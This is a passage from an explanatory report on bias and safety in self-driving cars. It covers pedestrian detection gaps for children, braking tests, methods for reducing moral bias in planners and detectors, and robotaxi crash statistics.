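If misses were independent from one image to the next, a detector with the average miss rates from *Bias Behind the Wheel* would miss about 1.6% of children and 0.08% of adults five images in a row. The gap would shrink from 20 percentage points to less than two, but the detector would go from missing children nearly twice as often as adults to missing them about 20 times as often. Misses aren't independent, because a child behind a parked car is hard to see in every image until she steps out, so tracking people across images will help less than this calculation suggests. An audit would also need to record when the car first detects each person, since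 detecting a child half a second before impact may be too late.

Many self-driving cars also use lidar, which measures distances with laser pulses. *Methodology for an Analysis of Influencing Factors on 3D Object Detection Performance* (Kuznietsov, Schweickard and Peters, 2024) compared three camera detectors with three lidar detectors on driving data from Boston and Singapore. The camera detectors missed between 43% and 48% of pedestrians and the lidar detectors between 15% and 37%. Distance affected the camera detectors more, while the lidar detectors were more likely to miss people who were standing, sitting or lying down than people who were moving. Distance may therefore matter less with lidar, but lidar may be less reliable at detecting someone who has collapsed in the road. The data contained no fog or heavy rain.

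Systems that combine lidar with cameras still do worse on children than on adults. The 2026 revision of *Long-Tailed 3D Detection via Multi-Modal Fusion* (2023) reports that one such system scored 89.2 out of 100 for adults and 32.1 for children. For children more than 30 metres away, it scored 1.5. The scores fall when the system misses someone, but also when it raises a false alarm or labels a child as an adult, so they aren't miss rates. The researchers think children and adults are easy to confuse because a small child nearby can look like a tall adult further away.

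The lidar detector in this system found 95.5% of all pedestrians, so it may well detect most children and mislabel them. But children are such a small share of pedestrians that the overall figure could be high even if the detector missed many of them. Mislabelling a child is less dangerous than missing one, though it still matters if the car is supposed to leave children extra room because they may run into the road.

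### Tests of commercial cars

Tests of complete cars show whether a car stops for a pedestrian, which tests of its detector alone cannot. *High-visibility clothing may thwart pedestrian crash prevention sensors*, published in January 2025 by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), an American research group, describes tests of automatic emergency braking in three ordinary cars. The cars approached an adult-sized dummy at 40 km/h in the dark or under crossing lights. Zino, in *High-Visibility Clothing Thwarts Crash Avoidance Systems*, reports that a Honda CR-V hit the dummy in 84% of runs and a Mazda CX-5 in 88%, while a Subaru Forester hit it only once. Neither the Honda nor the Mazda slowed at all when the dummy wore clothing with reflective material. Road workers wear such clothing to be safer, so these cars endanger people who take precautions, much like Goodall's car that hits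 the motorcyclist wearing a helmet.

The American motoring organisation AAA ran a similar test on four sedans later in 2025, according to ConsumerAffairs' *Pedestrian safety tech improving, but still inconsistent at night, AAA finds*. AASHTO Journal's *AAA: Pedestrian Safety Systems for Vehicles Improving* reports that the cars avoided the dummy in 60% of night-time runs, compared with none in 2019. High-visibility clothing helped some cars but made others fail to detect the dummy. AAA used only an adult dummy, so we can't tell from its test whether the improvement extends to children. The systems tested are also meant to assist a human driver, and a robotaxi usually has more sensors.

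In 2023, the news site The Intercept obtained internal documents about how the working robotaxi fleet of Cruise, then General Motors' self-driving division, detected and responded to children. Gizmodo's *Cruise knew its robotaxis struggled to detect children* (2023) quotes a safety assessment which warned that the cars "may not exercise additional care around children" and said that Cruise needed a way to tell children from adults. The published excerpts give no miss rates, so they can't show how much worse the cars were at detecting children than adults. In one test drive, according to The Daily Beast's *Cruise Kept Driverless Cars on the Road Despite Issues Detecting Children*, the car hit a child-sized dummy at 45 km/h even though the software had recognised it, a failure that an audit of miss rates would not have counted.

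## Methods for reducing moral bias and the evidence for each

Some methods for reducing moral bias change the preference data, others change the detector or the rule that chooses a trajectory, and the swap test checks the finished system. Several are still only proposals. The choice of method depends on where the fault lies. The Cruise car that recognised a child-sized dummy and hit it anyway, for example, needed a different repair from a car that fails to detect a child.

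### Reweighting the people who answered

The people who answer a survey often differ from the people who will share the road with the car. Pollsters have a standard correction for this. *Behaviours and attitudes in response to the COVID-19 pandemic*, a study based on a Facebook survey, sorts respondents into cells by sex, age and region. Everyone in cell $i$ gets the weight

$$w_i = \frac{p_i}{\hat{p}_i}$$

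where $p_i$ is the cell's share of the population and $\hat{p}_i$ is its share of the sample.

Suppose 1,000 people are asked whether a car should wait behind a cyclist or squeeze past. Of these, 800 drive and 200 don't, while the population is 60% drivers and 40% non-drivers. If 30% of the drivers and 80% of the non-drivers want the car to wait, that is 40% of the sample. The weights are 0.6/0.8 = 0.75 for drivers and 0.4/0.2 = 2 for non-drivers, which raise the share who want the car to wait to 50%.

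Weighting makes the result less precise. A common formula for the effective sample size is $(\sum w)^2 / \sum w^2$, which gives 800 here, so the 1,000 answers are about as precise as 800 from a perfectly balanced sample. If only ten of the 1,000 were non-drivers, each would have a weight of 40 and the effective sample size would be about 61. If one of those ten changed her answer, the national result would move by four percentage points. *Need for affect, need for cognition, and the desire for independence*, a study of opinion in Catalonia, acknowledges that weights work poorly in opt-in surveys when the cells are small. The researchers behind the Facebook survey dropped one week of Spanish data because fewer than 100 people had completed the questionnaire.

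Weighting also can't correct for differences between people who take the survey and people in the same demographic group who don't. For example, young men who visit a website about fatal self-driving car crashes may not think like other young men. Even a perfectly weighted survey would still reflect the public's prejudices.

### Asking from behind a veil

People tend to favour the rule that protects them. *Self-protective and self-sacrificing preferences of pedestrians and passengers in moral dilemmas* found that taking the perspective of a passenger, a pedestrian or an observer strongly influenced what people wanted the car to do. Rawls proposed countering this kind of self-interest with the veil of ignorance, a thought experiment in which people choose rules without knowing who they will be.

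*Veil-Of-Ignorance Reasoning Favors the Greater Good* (Huang, Greene and Bazerman, 2019) turned the veil of ignorance into an exercise. In the driving version, a car can stay on course and kill nine pedestrians or swerve and kill its one passenger. Participants first imagined having an equal chance of being any of the ten people. They would then have a one in ten chance of dying if the law made the car swerve, and a nine in ten chance if it made the car stay on course. Afterwards, they answered the ordinary question of what such cars should be required to do.

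Participants who had done the exercise were more likely to choose the option that saved more people. The same happened in a medical dilemma and in a real choice between a more and a less effective charity. Huang and colleagues ruled out some other explanations, including that participants were merely thinking about probabilities or taking other people's perspectives in general.

*Moral Decision Making* objects that the exercise told participants to answer "from a purely self-interested perspective", so they may have just maximised their own odds. But Harsanyi's argument relies on self-interest, because a selfish person who could equally be anyone has to consider everyone's interests. This weakens the objection, though it still shows that the exercise nearly determines the answer. Anyone who can compare one in ten with nine in ten will choose to swerve, so the result is weak evidence that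 swerving is right.

In *Moral reasoning behind the veil of ignorance*, Bruno, Spoto and colleagues (2023) made the choice harder by adding a third option. They analysed the answers of 239 Italians (average age 28) who read about a car that was about to hit three pedestrians. The car could protect its passenger, which left two of the pedestrians with a 1% chance of survival. It could save the most people, which left the passenger with a 1% chance and the pedestrians with 99% each. Or it could help the worst-off, which gave the passenger a 42% chance and the pedestrians 38%, 38% and 90%.

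Participants chose three times. They first saw only the percentages, then also saw which person each percentage applied to, and finally learned whether they were the passenger or one of the pedestrians facing the 1% chance.

| What the car does | Expected survivors | No roles shown | Roles shown | Answering as passenger | Answering as pedestrian |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Protects its passenger | 2.00 | 4% | 6% | 28% | 5% |
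| Saves the most people | 2.98 | 64% | 52% | 28% | 72% |
| Helps the worst-off | 2.08 | 33% | 42% | 44% | 23% |

When people knew whether they were passengers or pedestrians, support for saving the most people differed by 45 percentage points between the two groups. The veil of ignorance is meant to remove this bias. Many surveys ask everyone to imagine being the passenger, so they would measure only the passengers' side of it.

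The veil didn't produce agreement, though. Bruno and colleagues describe the expected value of helping the worst-off as just below that of saving the most people, but their own percentages imply about 30% fewer expected survivors. Between a third and two fifths of participants chose to help the worst-off anyway. Contrary to what the researchers expected from Rawls's theory, this choice was less popular when participants knew least. Everyone answered the three versions in the same order, which may have affected this result. After a second study, the researchers concluded that the order in which people receive the information matters.

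Veil-of-ignorance reasoning also hides only the personal facts that the question tells people to ignore. In *Veil-of-Ignorance Reasoning Mitigates Self-Serving Bias*, Huang, Bernhard and colleagues asked people to choose a policy for allocating scarce ventilators as if they didn't know whether they were young or old. This removed participants' self-interest but made them more willing to save younger patients. Older participants, who had opposed this, came to support it. A carmaker that used the method in Germany could find impartial public support for a rule favoring the young, which the law there forbids.

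People can also use the veil to choose general principles. *Using the Veil of Ignorance to align AI systems* takes up a proposal by the philosopher Iason Gabriel to do this for AI, partly because the public can understand and dispute a principle more easily than a large set of individual choices. For a car, people might choose how much risk any one person should have to bear so that others arrive sooner, and they would have a reason to think carefully because they might turn out to be the cyclist who bears that risk.

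### Calibrating the raters

A team can calibrate the raters who train a reward model by having them judge the same practice cases, discuss their disagreements and try again. Mbrice and colleagues suggest calibration as a remedy for the bias they saw in their two raters, but they didn't test it. They had used a similar process on their codebook, rewriting unclear rules until two graders applied them consistently to the scenarios, but they didn't record how closely the graders agreed.

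The usual measure of agreement between two raters is Cohen's kappa:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is the share of cases on which they agree and $p_e$ is the share on which they would agree by chance. If each rater chooses "keep course" in 70 of 100 cases, $p_e$ is $0.7^2 + 0.3^2 = 0.58$. If they agree in 79 cases, kappa is 0.21/0.42, or 0.5. When Li and colleagues had two people label pedestrians' sex and age for *Bias Behind the Wheel*, kappa was between 0.80 and 0.93. It is much harder to get people to agree on moral judgments, as the Dutch survey's agreement of 0.29 suggests.

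High agreement between raters doesn't show that they are fair, because they may share the same prejudice. Reversing the default is a better check for omission bias. *OMIT the Action* (2026) does this with language models. The model gives a tentative answer, evaluates the same dilemma afresh with the default reversed, and then answers the original question.

Researchers could show human raters two versions of the same dilemma. In one, the car will hit two people unless the rater makes it swerve into one person. In the other, the car will swerve into the one person unless the rater makes it keep course. A rater who never intervenes is responding to the default, and one who spares the two people both times cares about how many people are hit. A rater who always wants the car to keep course, even when that requires intervening, may have a principle against steering into people.

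The German commission has a similar principle, so training raters to abandon it would be a mistake unless the maker has openly chosen to minimise deaths. Calibration removes carelessness and confusion, but it can also pressure raters to adopt the team's moral view, and the preference data would then no longer reflect what they thought.

### Moral data made by a machine

*When is it right and good for an intelligent autonomous vehicle* (Narayanan, 2019) proposes that the machine generate its own moral training data, so that it doesn't pick up prejudices from people's answers. The main example is a car that has to decide when to take control from its human driver.

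The software uses fuzzy logic, in which a statement can be partly true. A speed of 40 mph is entirely low-risk, 80 mph is entirely high-risk, and 60 mph is half low-risk and half high-risk. One part of the software assesses whether taking control from the driver is right, and another assesses whether it is good for the driver, taking the driver's autonomy into account. Each of these parts has only two principles, which cover the extreme cases. For instance, taking control is right if the distance to the next car, the lane position and the speed are all high-risk. A third part combines the two results.

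Narayanan fed the software simulated sensor readings to produce 308 samples, and a learning program turned these into rules. One rule is that the car should take over when the distance risk is at least 5 out of 10, the lane risk is at least 8 and the speed is above 66 mph. The rules classified all 308 samples correctly, and the method did equally well on samples held back from training. But the samples came from Narayanan's own formulas, so this shows only that the learning program could recover those formulas, not that the rules are right or less biased than rules learned from people.

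Narayanan's method replaces the prejudices of survey respondents with the values of one designer. In his second example, a child is in front of the car and an adult is on the pavement. One of the designer's principles is that avoiding a young pedestrian is good. From 26 samples, the program learned to drive straight on if the person ahead is over 30, and to swerve for someone under 20 unless swerving is very likely to kill. The principle about young pedestrians ranks lives by age, though Narayanan calls the starting principles uncontroversial.

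He acknowledges that people have to supply the first principles and the definitions of risk. The approach still has an advantage over relying on millions of survey answers, because a critic can read a handful of principles in a minute and object to them.

### Retraining the detector

A detector learns from penalties for its mistakes on training images. If few of the images show children, the detector can do well overall while often missing children. Engineers can collect more images of children, show the existing ones more often during training, or increase the penalty for errors on children.

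*Analyzing and Mitigating Bias for Vulnerable Classes* (2024) increases the penalties for cyclists and motorcyclists. Pedestrians made up 21.61% of its data, cyclists 2.46% and motorcyclists 2.42%. Each class gets a weight equal to one divided by its share, so a mistake about a cyclist counts 21.61/2.46, or about 8.8 times, as much as a mistake about a pedestrian. The penalty for an object of true class $y$ is

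$$L = -w_y \ln q_y$$

where $q_y$ is the probability that the detector gave to the correct class.

This method makes the detector treat the classes as if they were equally common. Suppose one in ten blurred figures of a certain kind is a cyclist and the rest are pedestrians. The detector minimises its average penalty by giving "cyclist" a probability of 10% under equal weights, but about 49% under these weights. It will recognise more cyclists, but it will also call more pedestrians cyclists, and the planner may then overestimate how fast those pedestrians can move.

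The weights would have to be more extreme for children. The images that Li and colleagues labelled contained 33 adults for every child. If a detector learned from a similar mix, with each child weighted 33 times as heavily as each adult, it might memorise those few children instead of learning what children look like. Engineers would also need labels that show which pedestrians are children.

Li and colleagues propose several remedies, including altered or synthetic images of the groups that detectors miss, but they didn't retrain any detectors. They repeated their audit with only 80%, 60%, 40% and 20% of the adults, and the age gap of the detector Faster R-CNN stayed between 20.7 and 20.9 percentage points. This was expected, because removing adults at random from the test images barely changes the share of adults that a detector misses. The result shows that the mix of people in the test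 doesn't cause the gap, but it doesn't show whether a better mix in training would close it.

A proper test would report each group's miss rate before and after retraining, as well as the overall rate. In a hypothetical example, a detector encounters 970 adults and 30 children and misses 24% of the adults and 44% of the children, close to the averages in the audit. Retraining lowers the children's miss rate to 34% and raises the adults' to 25%. The gap between the groups shrinks from 20 points to 9, but the overall miss rate rises from 24.6% to 25.3%, so an engineer who looked at only one of these figures would accept or reject the change depending on which one it was. The retrained detector finds three more children and misses about ten more adults. Whether that is an improvement depends on how much more a child's safety should count than an adult's, which is a moral question. Adding good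 images of children without removing any images of adults might avoid the choice.

### Correcting for darkness

Detectors miss more people at night, so Li and colleagues suggest brightening dark images before the detector sees them. They didn't try this either, but their comparison of day and night gives a rough idea of how much it could achieve. In the revised audit, the eight detectors had these average miss rates:

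| | Day | Night |
|---|---|---|
| Adults | 18.8% | 37.7% |
| Children | 41.3% | 63.2% |
| Men | 17.2% | 33.2% |
| Women | 17.3% | 36.6% |

If brightening made night images as easy as daytime ones, the detectors would miss about a third fewer children. The gap between children and adults would only fall from 25.5 percentage points to 22.5, and in relative terms it would grow, with children 2.2 times as likely as adults to be missed, up from 1.7. The gap between men and women would almost disappear. Brightening is therefore a promising safety measure and might remove the bias against women at night, but it won't do much about the bias against children.

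This estimate is probably optimistic, because software can't restore detail that the camera never recorded, and brightening an image also brightens its noise. The researchers also suggest raising contrast, but their results give little reason to expect that to help much. The age gap was 18.3 points in the lowest-contrast images, 21.1 in the middle group and 18.1 in the highest-contrast images.

### Leaving out personal features

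The simplest way to stop a decision rule from using sex, age or status is to withhold that information. Tests by Yoldas and colleagues offer some support for this. On average, their models chose to stop more often when the description left out the pedestrian's personal features or called them unclear. But the language model Mistral chose to stop slightly less often when the description didn't mention sex. The researchers suggest filtering out such details before they reach the driving model, but they did not test this.

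The model that described the street scenes mentioned the pedestrian's sex in 258 of 3,346 descriptions. A filter would have to remove both explicit words such as "woman" and details that suggest the pedestrian's sex, such as a long skirt.

Even when a feature such as sex is carefully left out, a stand-in, such as a skirt, can still reveal it. *Normative uncertainty and societal preferences* compared the answers of 51,122 Moral Machine visitors with ethical theories. It left out sex, fitness and social status because the theories don't distinguish people by them, but it kept pregnancy, which reveals sex.

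In a driving system, body size can act as a proxy for being a child. In the audit by Li and colleagues, no child's bounding box was more than 400 pixels tall. A rule that gives low priority to small figures, perhaps because they are usually far away, will therefore give low priority to children.

Walking speed can be a proxy for old age or disability. Suppose a planner brakes later for anyone walking slower than 0.8 metres per second, because slow walkers are less likely to reach the car's path before it passes. If 40% of people over 80 walk that slowly and only 4% of younger adults do, the planner will brake late for people over 80 ten times as often as for younger adults, even with no information about age.

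In Goodall's example of the two motorcyclists, a helmet is a stand-in for carefulness. If women in some city wear helmets more often than men, a car that steers towards helmeted riders also tends to steer towards women.

Engineers can look for stand-ins for a removed feature, such as age, by training a separate program to guess it from the remaining information. If the program can guess age well from height and speed, removing age hasn't kept it out of the decision. Engineers can't delete height and speed too, because the planner needs them to predict where people will go. A planner that used a walking speed of 1.4 metres per second for everyone would predict that any pedestrian would cross a seven-metre road in five seconds, but someone walking at 0.8 metres per second would still have three metres to go.

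### Limits on the risk each group bears

A fairness constraint leaves the planner free to use what it needs and limits the result instead. For each group $g$, the average risk over many trips has to stay below a limit:

$$\bar{R}_g \le L_g$$

The equality term in the Munich planner compares the people in one scene, whereas this constraint compares groups over months. A fleet could enforce it by adding an extra weight $\lambda_g$ to the group's risk in the cost function and updating the weight regularly:

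$$\lambda_g \leftarrow \max\big(0,\ \lambda_g + \eta(\bar{R}_g - L_g)\big)$$

Here $\eta$ sets how quickly the extra weight changes. Suppose the limit for cyclists is 2 units of risk per thousand encounters, the fleet's average is 3, and $\eta$ is 0.5. The extra weight rises from 0 to 0.5, so a cyclist's risk now counts 1.5 times as much as before. If the average falls to 2.4 the next month, the extra weight rises to 0.7. It stops rising once the fleet meets the limit.

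Limiting each group's risk is better than requiring equal risk across groups, because a fleet can equalise risk by endangering its passengers more. There is little direct evidence for either method in a planner. Li and colleagues suggest fairness constraints for training detectors, again without testing them. The Munich simulations show that changing the weights can shift harm from cyclists and pedestrians to people in cars, as a limit would need to do, but they didn't include a limit for any group.

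The constraint also depends on accurate risk records. If the fleet calculates risk from its own detections, a child it never detects adds nothing to the average risk for children. Poor detection would then make children look safe, and the extra weight on their risk would fall. An outside auditor would have to measure the risk from video or crash reports. Telling cyclists from drivers is easy, but to set limits for old people the fleet would have to estimate everyone's age, which is information that omission is meant to exclude.

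### A monitor with a veto

A veto monitor is separate software that checks the planner's choice and blocks it if it crosses a moral limit. Narayanan distinguishes three ways of connecting ethical software to a car's controls. The software can produce comments on the driving without affecting it, its output can be combined with that of the controls, or every action can require its approval. Only the last, which he calls serial coupling, is a veto. He describes it as a possibility but didn't build it into a car. The Delft supervisor is milder because it makes the planner search again without blocking anything.

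Suppose the monitor blocks any trajectory that gives anyone a risk above 0.02. A close pass would give the cyclist 0.03 and a wide pass would give the oncoming driver 0.024, so the monitor blocks both and the car waits. But if a lorry is approaching fast from behind, waiting might give the passenger a risk of 0.05, and the monitor would block all three options. It therefore needs a fallback, such as choosing the lowest risk available, which will entirely determine how the car behaves in the worst emergencies.

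A regulator could inspect a monitor that is a short program with a few limits, even if the planner is a very large neural network. But if the monitor relies on the same detector as the planner, it can't flag a danger to someone the detector missed. It also doesn't detect patterns. A planner that always gives cyclists a risk of 0.019 and drivers 0.004 would never trigger it. To catch that, the monitor would also have to keep records and apply group limits.

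### The swap test

In a swap test, an engineer replaces one person in a scene with another, keeps everything else the same and sees whether the car's decision changes. If $d_i(A)$ is 1 when the car stops for person A in scene $i$ and 0 when it doesn't, the score over $n$ scenes is

$$S = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\big[d_i(A) - d_i(B)\big]$$

A score of zero means the car stops equally often for both. Takemoto measures language models' preferences similarly, as the average change in the probability of a choice when one feature changes.

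Suppose a car is tested on 100 scenes, each shown once with a man and once with a woman but otherwise unchanged. It stops for both in 80 scenes, only for the man in 12, only for the woman in 6 and for neither in 2. It stops for 92 men and 86 women, so the score is 0.06. The decision changes with gender in 18 scenes. If an unbiased system made those changes at random, the split would be at least this uneven about a quarter of the time, so 100 scenes aren't enough to show bias. With the same proportions in 3,157 scenes, the number Yoldas and colleagues used, chance would almost never produce such an uneven split.

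The score would be zero if the car had stopped only for the man in nine scenes and only for the woman in nine others, even though the pedestrian's sex would have changed the decision in 18% of scenes. Engineers should therefore also report the share of scenes in which the decision changed.

The description of a person is easy to change in a written scene. Yoldas and colleagues wrote 14 versions of every scene for disability alone and 56 for combinations of sex and disability. Some of Qwen-3's lowest stopping rates were for people described by two features at once, which a test that changes only one feature at a time would miss.

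Swapping people in images is harder because a new person also brings new clothes, shadows and edges. Simulators offer more control. *Attention Is Not Relevance* (2026) removes one object at a time from a simulated scene, keeps the rest fixed and measures how the driving changes. Engineers could swap people in the same way. But the planner it tests works from a list of objects, so a similar swap test would not reveal a detector that overlooks children. *Beyond the Leaderboard* (2026) changes a pedestrian or the lighting in real camera frames and records whether the car's plan becomes more or less cautious, which a lower score alone doesn't show.

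The direction matters most when the two people differ in how easily they are hurt. Suppose a car drives past a 30-year-old and an 80-year-old at 30 km/h, with a 0.02 probability of hitting either. If the harm would be 0.2 for the younger person and 0.5 for the older one, multiplying probability by harm gives risks of 0.004 and 0.010. The car passes the swap test because it treats them identically, but the older person bears two and a half times the risk. A car that slowed down only for the older person would fail the test.

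Passing is therefore reassuring only for features that affect neither injury nor movement, such as skin colour, religion or wealth. For age and disability, a more sensible requirement is that the car never give the more fragile person less protection. Qwen-3, which stopped for 10% of people described as paralysed, would fail that requirement too.

| Method | Stage | Target | Evidence | Main cost |
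|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reweighting | Preference data | Groups with too few answers | Standard practice in surveys on other subjects | Less precise results |
| Veil of ignorance | Preference data | Favouring one's own role | Experiments with imagined crashes | Answers depend on wording and order |
| Rater calibration | Preference data | Careless or inconsistent judgments | Suggested for moral feedback, not yet tested | Time, and pressure to conform |
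| Machine-generated data | Preference data | Respondents' prejudices | Two small simulations | Designer's values take over |
| Rebalanced training | Perception | Missing children and other rare groups | Large measured gaps, little on the cure | New labels and more false alarms |
| Brightening | Perception | Missing people at night | Comparison of day and night images | Image noise |
| Omitting features | Decision rule | Direct use of sex, age or status | Most language models stopped more often | Stand-ins, and less care for fragile people |
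| Group risk limits | Decision rule | Uneven risk over many trips | Proposal | Records on each group, and delay |
| Veto monitor | Decision rule | Single plans above a limit | Proposal | Needless stops |
| Swap test | Finished system | Decisions that depend on who is there | Thousands of written scenes | Hard to interpret if injury risk differs |

### Equal treatment or equal safety

In the 80-year-old's case, two ideas of fairness conflict. Equal treatment means the car behaves the same way whoever is in front of it, while equal safety means everyone bears the same risk. A car can't achieve both when one person is easier to hurt. To give the older person a risk of 0.004, the car would have to cut the probability of hitting her from 0.02 to 0.008.

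Equal treatment is easier to check, and the car doesn't have to guess who is old or ill. It also keeps personal features out of the software, where someone might later use them to decide whose life matters less. But it leaves fragile people in the most danger, which is hard to defend to them as fair. The European expert group leaned towards equal safety. German law allows extra care before a crash but no weighing of lives during one. This is reasonable because slowing down early for an old woman delays other people by a few seconds, while favouring her in a crash could kill somebody else.

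A carmaker can often avoid the choice by giving everyone the care that the most fragile person needs. Suppose the car drives past all pedestrians at 20 km/h instead of 30, which halves the probability of a collision to 0.01 and reduces the harm to 0.1 for the younger person and 0.3 for the older one. Their risks fall to 0.001 and 0.003, so the older person is now safer than the younger one was before. The car still passes the swap test and doesn't need to know anyone's age, but the passenger loses six seconds for every 100 metres. The older person's risk is now three times the younger one's instead of two and a half times, which is less fair if judged only by the ratio, but both people are much safer.

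## Rare situations: test methods and fleet crash records

Swap tests and audits of perception need hundreds or thousands of similar scenes. Some dangerous situations, such as a wheelchair stuck on a crossing after dark, are too rare for that. These tail scenarios are a technical problem because developers have little data on them. They are also a moral problem, because unusual events don't endanger everyone equally and an average can hide who gets hurt.

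Suppose human drivers in some region seriously injure 100 people per billion miles, one of them in a wheelchair, while a robotaxi fleet injures 20, three of them in wheelchairs. The fleet is 80% safer overall but three times as dangerous to wheelchair users. Over 100 million miles, it would injure 0.3 wheelchair users on average, so its crash record would most likely include none and show only the overall improvement.

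Even a real improvement in safety may not excuse every death. In *AI vs. Human Drivers*, Schneier describes the objection that a drug company can't dismiss a death in a trial by saying that people would have died of cancer anyway. He finds the opposing case compelling too. If anything, the objection is stronger for cars, because pedestrians, unlike patients in a trial, haven't agreed to take part.

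### How many miles would be enough

In 2016, Kalra and Paddock, in *Driving to Safety*, calculated how far a fleet would have to drive to show that it is no deadlier than human drivers. In the simplest case, the fleet never has a fatal crash. If $F$ is the probability of a death per mile, the probability of driving $n$ miles without one is $(1-F)^n$. To show with 95% confidence that the fleet's rate is below $F$, that probability has to fall to 5%, which gives

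$$n = \frac{\ln(0.05)}{\ln(1-F)}$$

In 2013, 32,719 people died on American roads, or 1.09 per 100 million miles. With $F = 1.09 \times 10^{-8}$, the formula gives about 275 million miles. A fleet with the same death rate as human drivers would have only a 5% chance of driving that far without a death. A hundred test cars driving day and night at 25 mph would take about 12.5 years to cover the distance.

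One death raises the requirement to about 435 million miles, and a second raises it to about 578 million. Even a fleet whose true death rate was a fifth of the human rate would have a 45% chance of at least one death in 275 million miles. If a fleet's death rate were close to the human rate, measuring it to within 20% would take about 8.8 billion miles.

These distances seemed out of reach at the time, since Google's test cars had driven only about 1.3 million miles by 2015. Waymo, which began as Google's project, reports that its cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026. They were already driving more than 4 million miles a week earlier in the year, so the total must have passed 275 million in July.

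But a motorcyclist died in September 2025 after hitting the back of a Waymo car and landing in the path of another vehicle, according to Understanding AI's *Human drivers keep crashing into Waymos* (2026). If that is the only death that counts, the fleet needs to drive 435 million miles, which it would reach in spring 2027 at 4 million miles a week.

The required distance also depends on the benchmark death rate. Chen and colleagues give a rate of about 1.34 deaths per 100 million miles for 2022, which would lower the distance required with one death to about 354 million miles. Waymo has probably driven that far by now. But neither national rate is a fair comparison, because both include motorways, country roads and motorcycles.

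The units differ too. The national rate divides deaths by the miles driven by all vehicles, while a fleet's record includes any death in a crash that involves one of its cars. If two cars each drive 100 miles and then collide, there is one crash per 200 miles of traffic, but each car has crashed once in 100 miles. Comparing the fleet's figure with the traffic figure would then make an equally safe fleet look twice as dangerous. Waymo says it hasn't yet driven enough miles for a separate comparison of deaths in the areas it serves.

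### Crash rates in 2026

Injuries are common enough to compare. At 77 reported injuries per 100 million miles, Kalra and Paddock's formula requires fewer than 4 million injury-free miles. Waymo's latest comparison covers all 271.3 million miles. The table compares the number of crashes Waymo's cars had, regardless of fault, with the number average human drivers would have had over the same distance. The totals for any injury and for serious injuries are calculated from the reductions Waymo reports.

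| Type of crash | Human drivers (expected) | Waymo | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any injury | 1,024 | 183 | 82% |
| Serious injury or death | 58 | 3 | 95% |
| Injury, with a pedestrian | 93 | 7 | 93% |
| Injury, with a cyclist | 65 | 9 | 86% |
| Injury, with a motorcyclist | 43 | 8 | 82% |
| Injury, between vehicles at a junction | 404 | 15 | 96% |
| Injury, front of one vehicle into rear of another | 169 | 88 | 48% |

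*Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only Crash Rates by Crash Type to Human Benchmarks*, a peer-reviewed paper by Waymo researchers Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues, describes the method. The researchers take police records from the counties where the cars operate, leave out motorways and give more weight to the neighbourhoods where the cars drive most. They also raise the injury crash rate for human drivers, because about 32% of injury crashes go unreported to the police. Without that correction, the reduction in injury crashes would be about 74% instead of 82%, so most of the reduction doesn't depend on it.

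Axios' *Autonomous vehicles' blind spot* (2026) quotes Waymo's claim to be "more than 10 times safer than the average human driver." The fleet's serious-injury rate fits that claim, but its rate for injuries of any kind is a little under a fifth of the human rate.

The best independent check is IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), which covers about 50 million driverless miles from 2021 to 2024. Until a rule change in 2025, robotaxi companies had to report very minor bumps that a human driver would not, so the researchers counted only the crashes they judged a reasonable person would report to the police, which were 22% of 736 robotaxi crashes. By this standard, Waymo had 1.28 crashes per million miles, 68% fewer than the 4.06 for human drivers, according to TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026). Waymo also had 81% fewer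 injury crashes, which is very close to the company's own figure.

The results varied by city. Waymo had 76% fewer crashes than human drivers in Phoenix but only 35% fewer in San Francisco, and 4% more in Austin, where it had driven little. Waymo itself reports 90% fewer in San Francisco, but it counts only crashes with injuries. Both figures could be right if its cars there still have many crashes that only damage vehicles.

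An expert quoted by Northeastern University (2025) said that Waymo's cars seemed no deadlier than human drivers, but that calling them safer took the statistics "one step too far." That objection is still reasonable for deaths, but the IIHS study has since made it hard to defend for injuries.

Both comparisons use the average of all human drivers. Waymo would also like to compare its cars with sober, attentive drivers, but nobody records how many miles such people drive. British regulators have to hold the cars to the standard of a careful and competent driver, and they can't tell from these figures whether the cars meet it.

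### What the crash records leave out

Most other companies don't publish their mileage, so outsiders can't calculate their crash rates. Understanding AI reports that Apollo Go, the largest Chinese service with public figures, announced in February 2026 that it had driven more than 118 million driverless miles, but the Chinese government releases no crash data.

Jang (2026), in *Where ADS Crashes Differ*, makes up for the missing mileage data by comparing the mix of crash types. He used a language model to sort the reports that American operators had filed, then compared those from 2021 to 2024 with police-reported crashes. The share of single-vehicle crashes among driverless cars was 19% to 56% of the share among human drivers, depending on which crashes counted as serious enough to report. In the more serious rear-end crashes, other vehicles hit the driverless car about eight times as often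 as it hit them. This helps explain why rear-end crashes show the smallest reduction in Waymo's table. The method can't show whether any fleet crashes less often overall.

Jang also found that more than half of the driverless cars that crashed were empty. In crashes that involved a moderate or worse injury, an airbag deployment or a tow, somebody was hurt in 28% of those with driverless cars and 66% of those with human drivers. When the robotaxi had passengers, somebody was hurt in 44%, so empty cars explain about 42% of the gap. Waymo answers that its cars also have 82% fewer crashes with an airbag deployment, which happens whether or not anyone is inside. That is a good answer, and empty seats can't explain the figures for pedestrians and cyclists.

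The larger gap concerns rare situations. Seven crashes with injured pedestrians are enough to show that pedestrians as a group are much safer around these cars, since the reduction is still about 85% to 97% after allowing for chance. Seven is far too few to compare children with adults, which matters because the perception audits found that detectors miss children much more often. The records also cover little driving in snow, because none of the cities gets much of it. Waymo, like the police, counts a car as involved in a crash only if something touches it, so the comparison leaves out crashes between two other drivers swerving round a stopped robotaxi.

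### Average, worst case and conditional value at risk

Developers can't wait for such events to accumulate, so they have to decide in advance how a planner should treat an unlikely disaster. Expected risk is the average harm over everything that might happen, weighted by probability. The worst case is the harm in the single worst outcome, however improbable. Conditional value at risk, or CVaR, is the average harm in the worst few per cent of outcomes:

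$$\text{CVaR}_\alpha(f) = \min_\beta \left\{ \beta + \frac{\mathbb{E}[\max(f-\beta,\,0)]}{1-\alpha} \right\}$$

Here $f$ is the uncertain harm, and $\alpha$ is 0.95 for the worst 5% of outcomes. The minimum occurs when $\beta$ equals the harm at which the worst 5% begins, which financial analysts call the value at risk.

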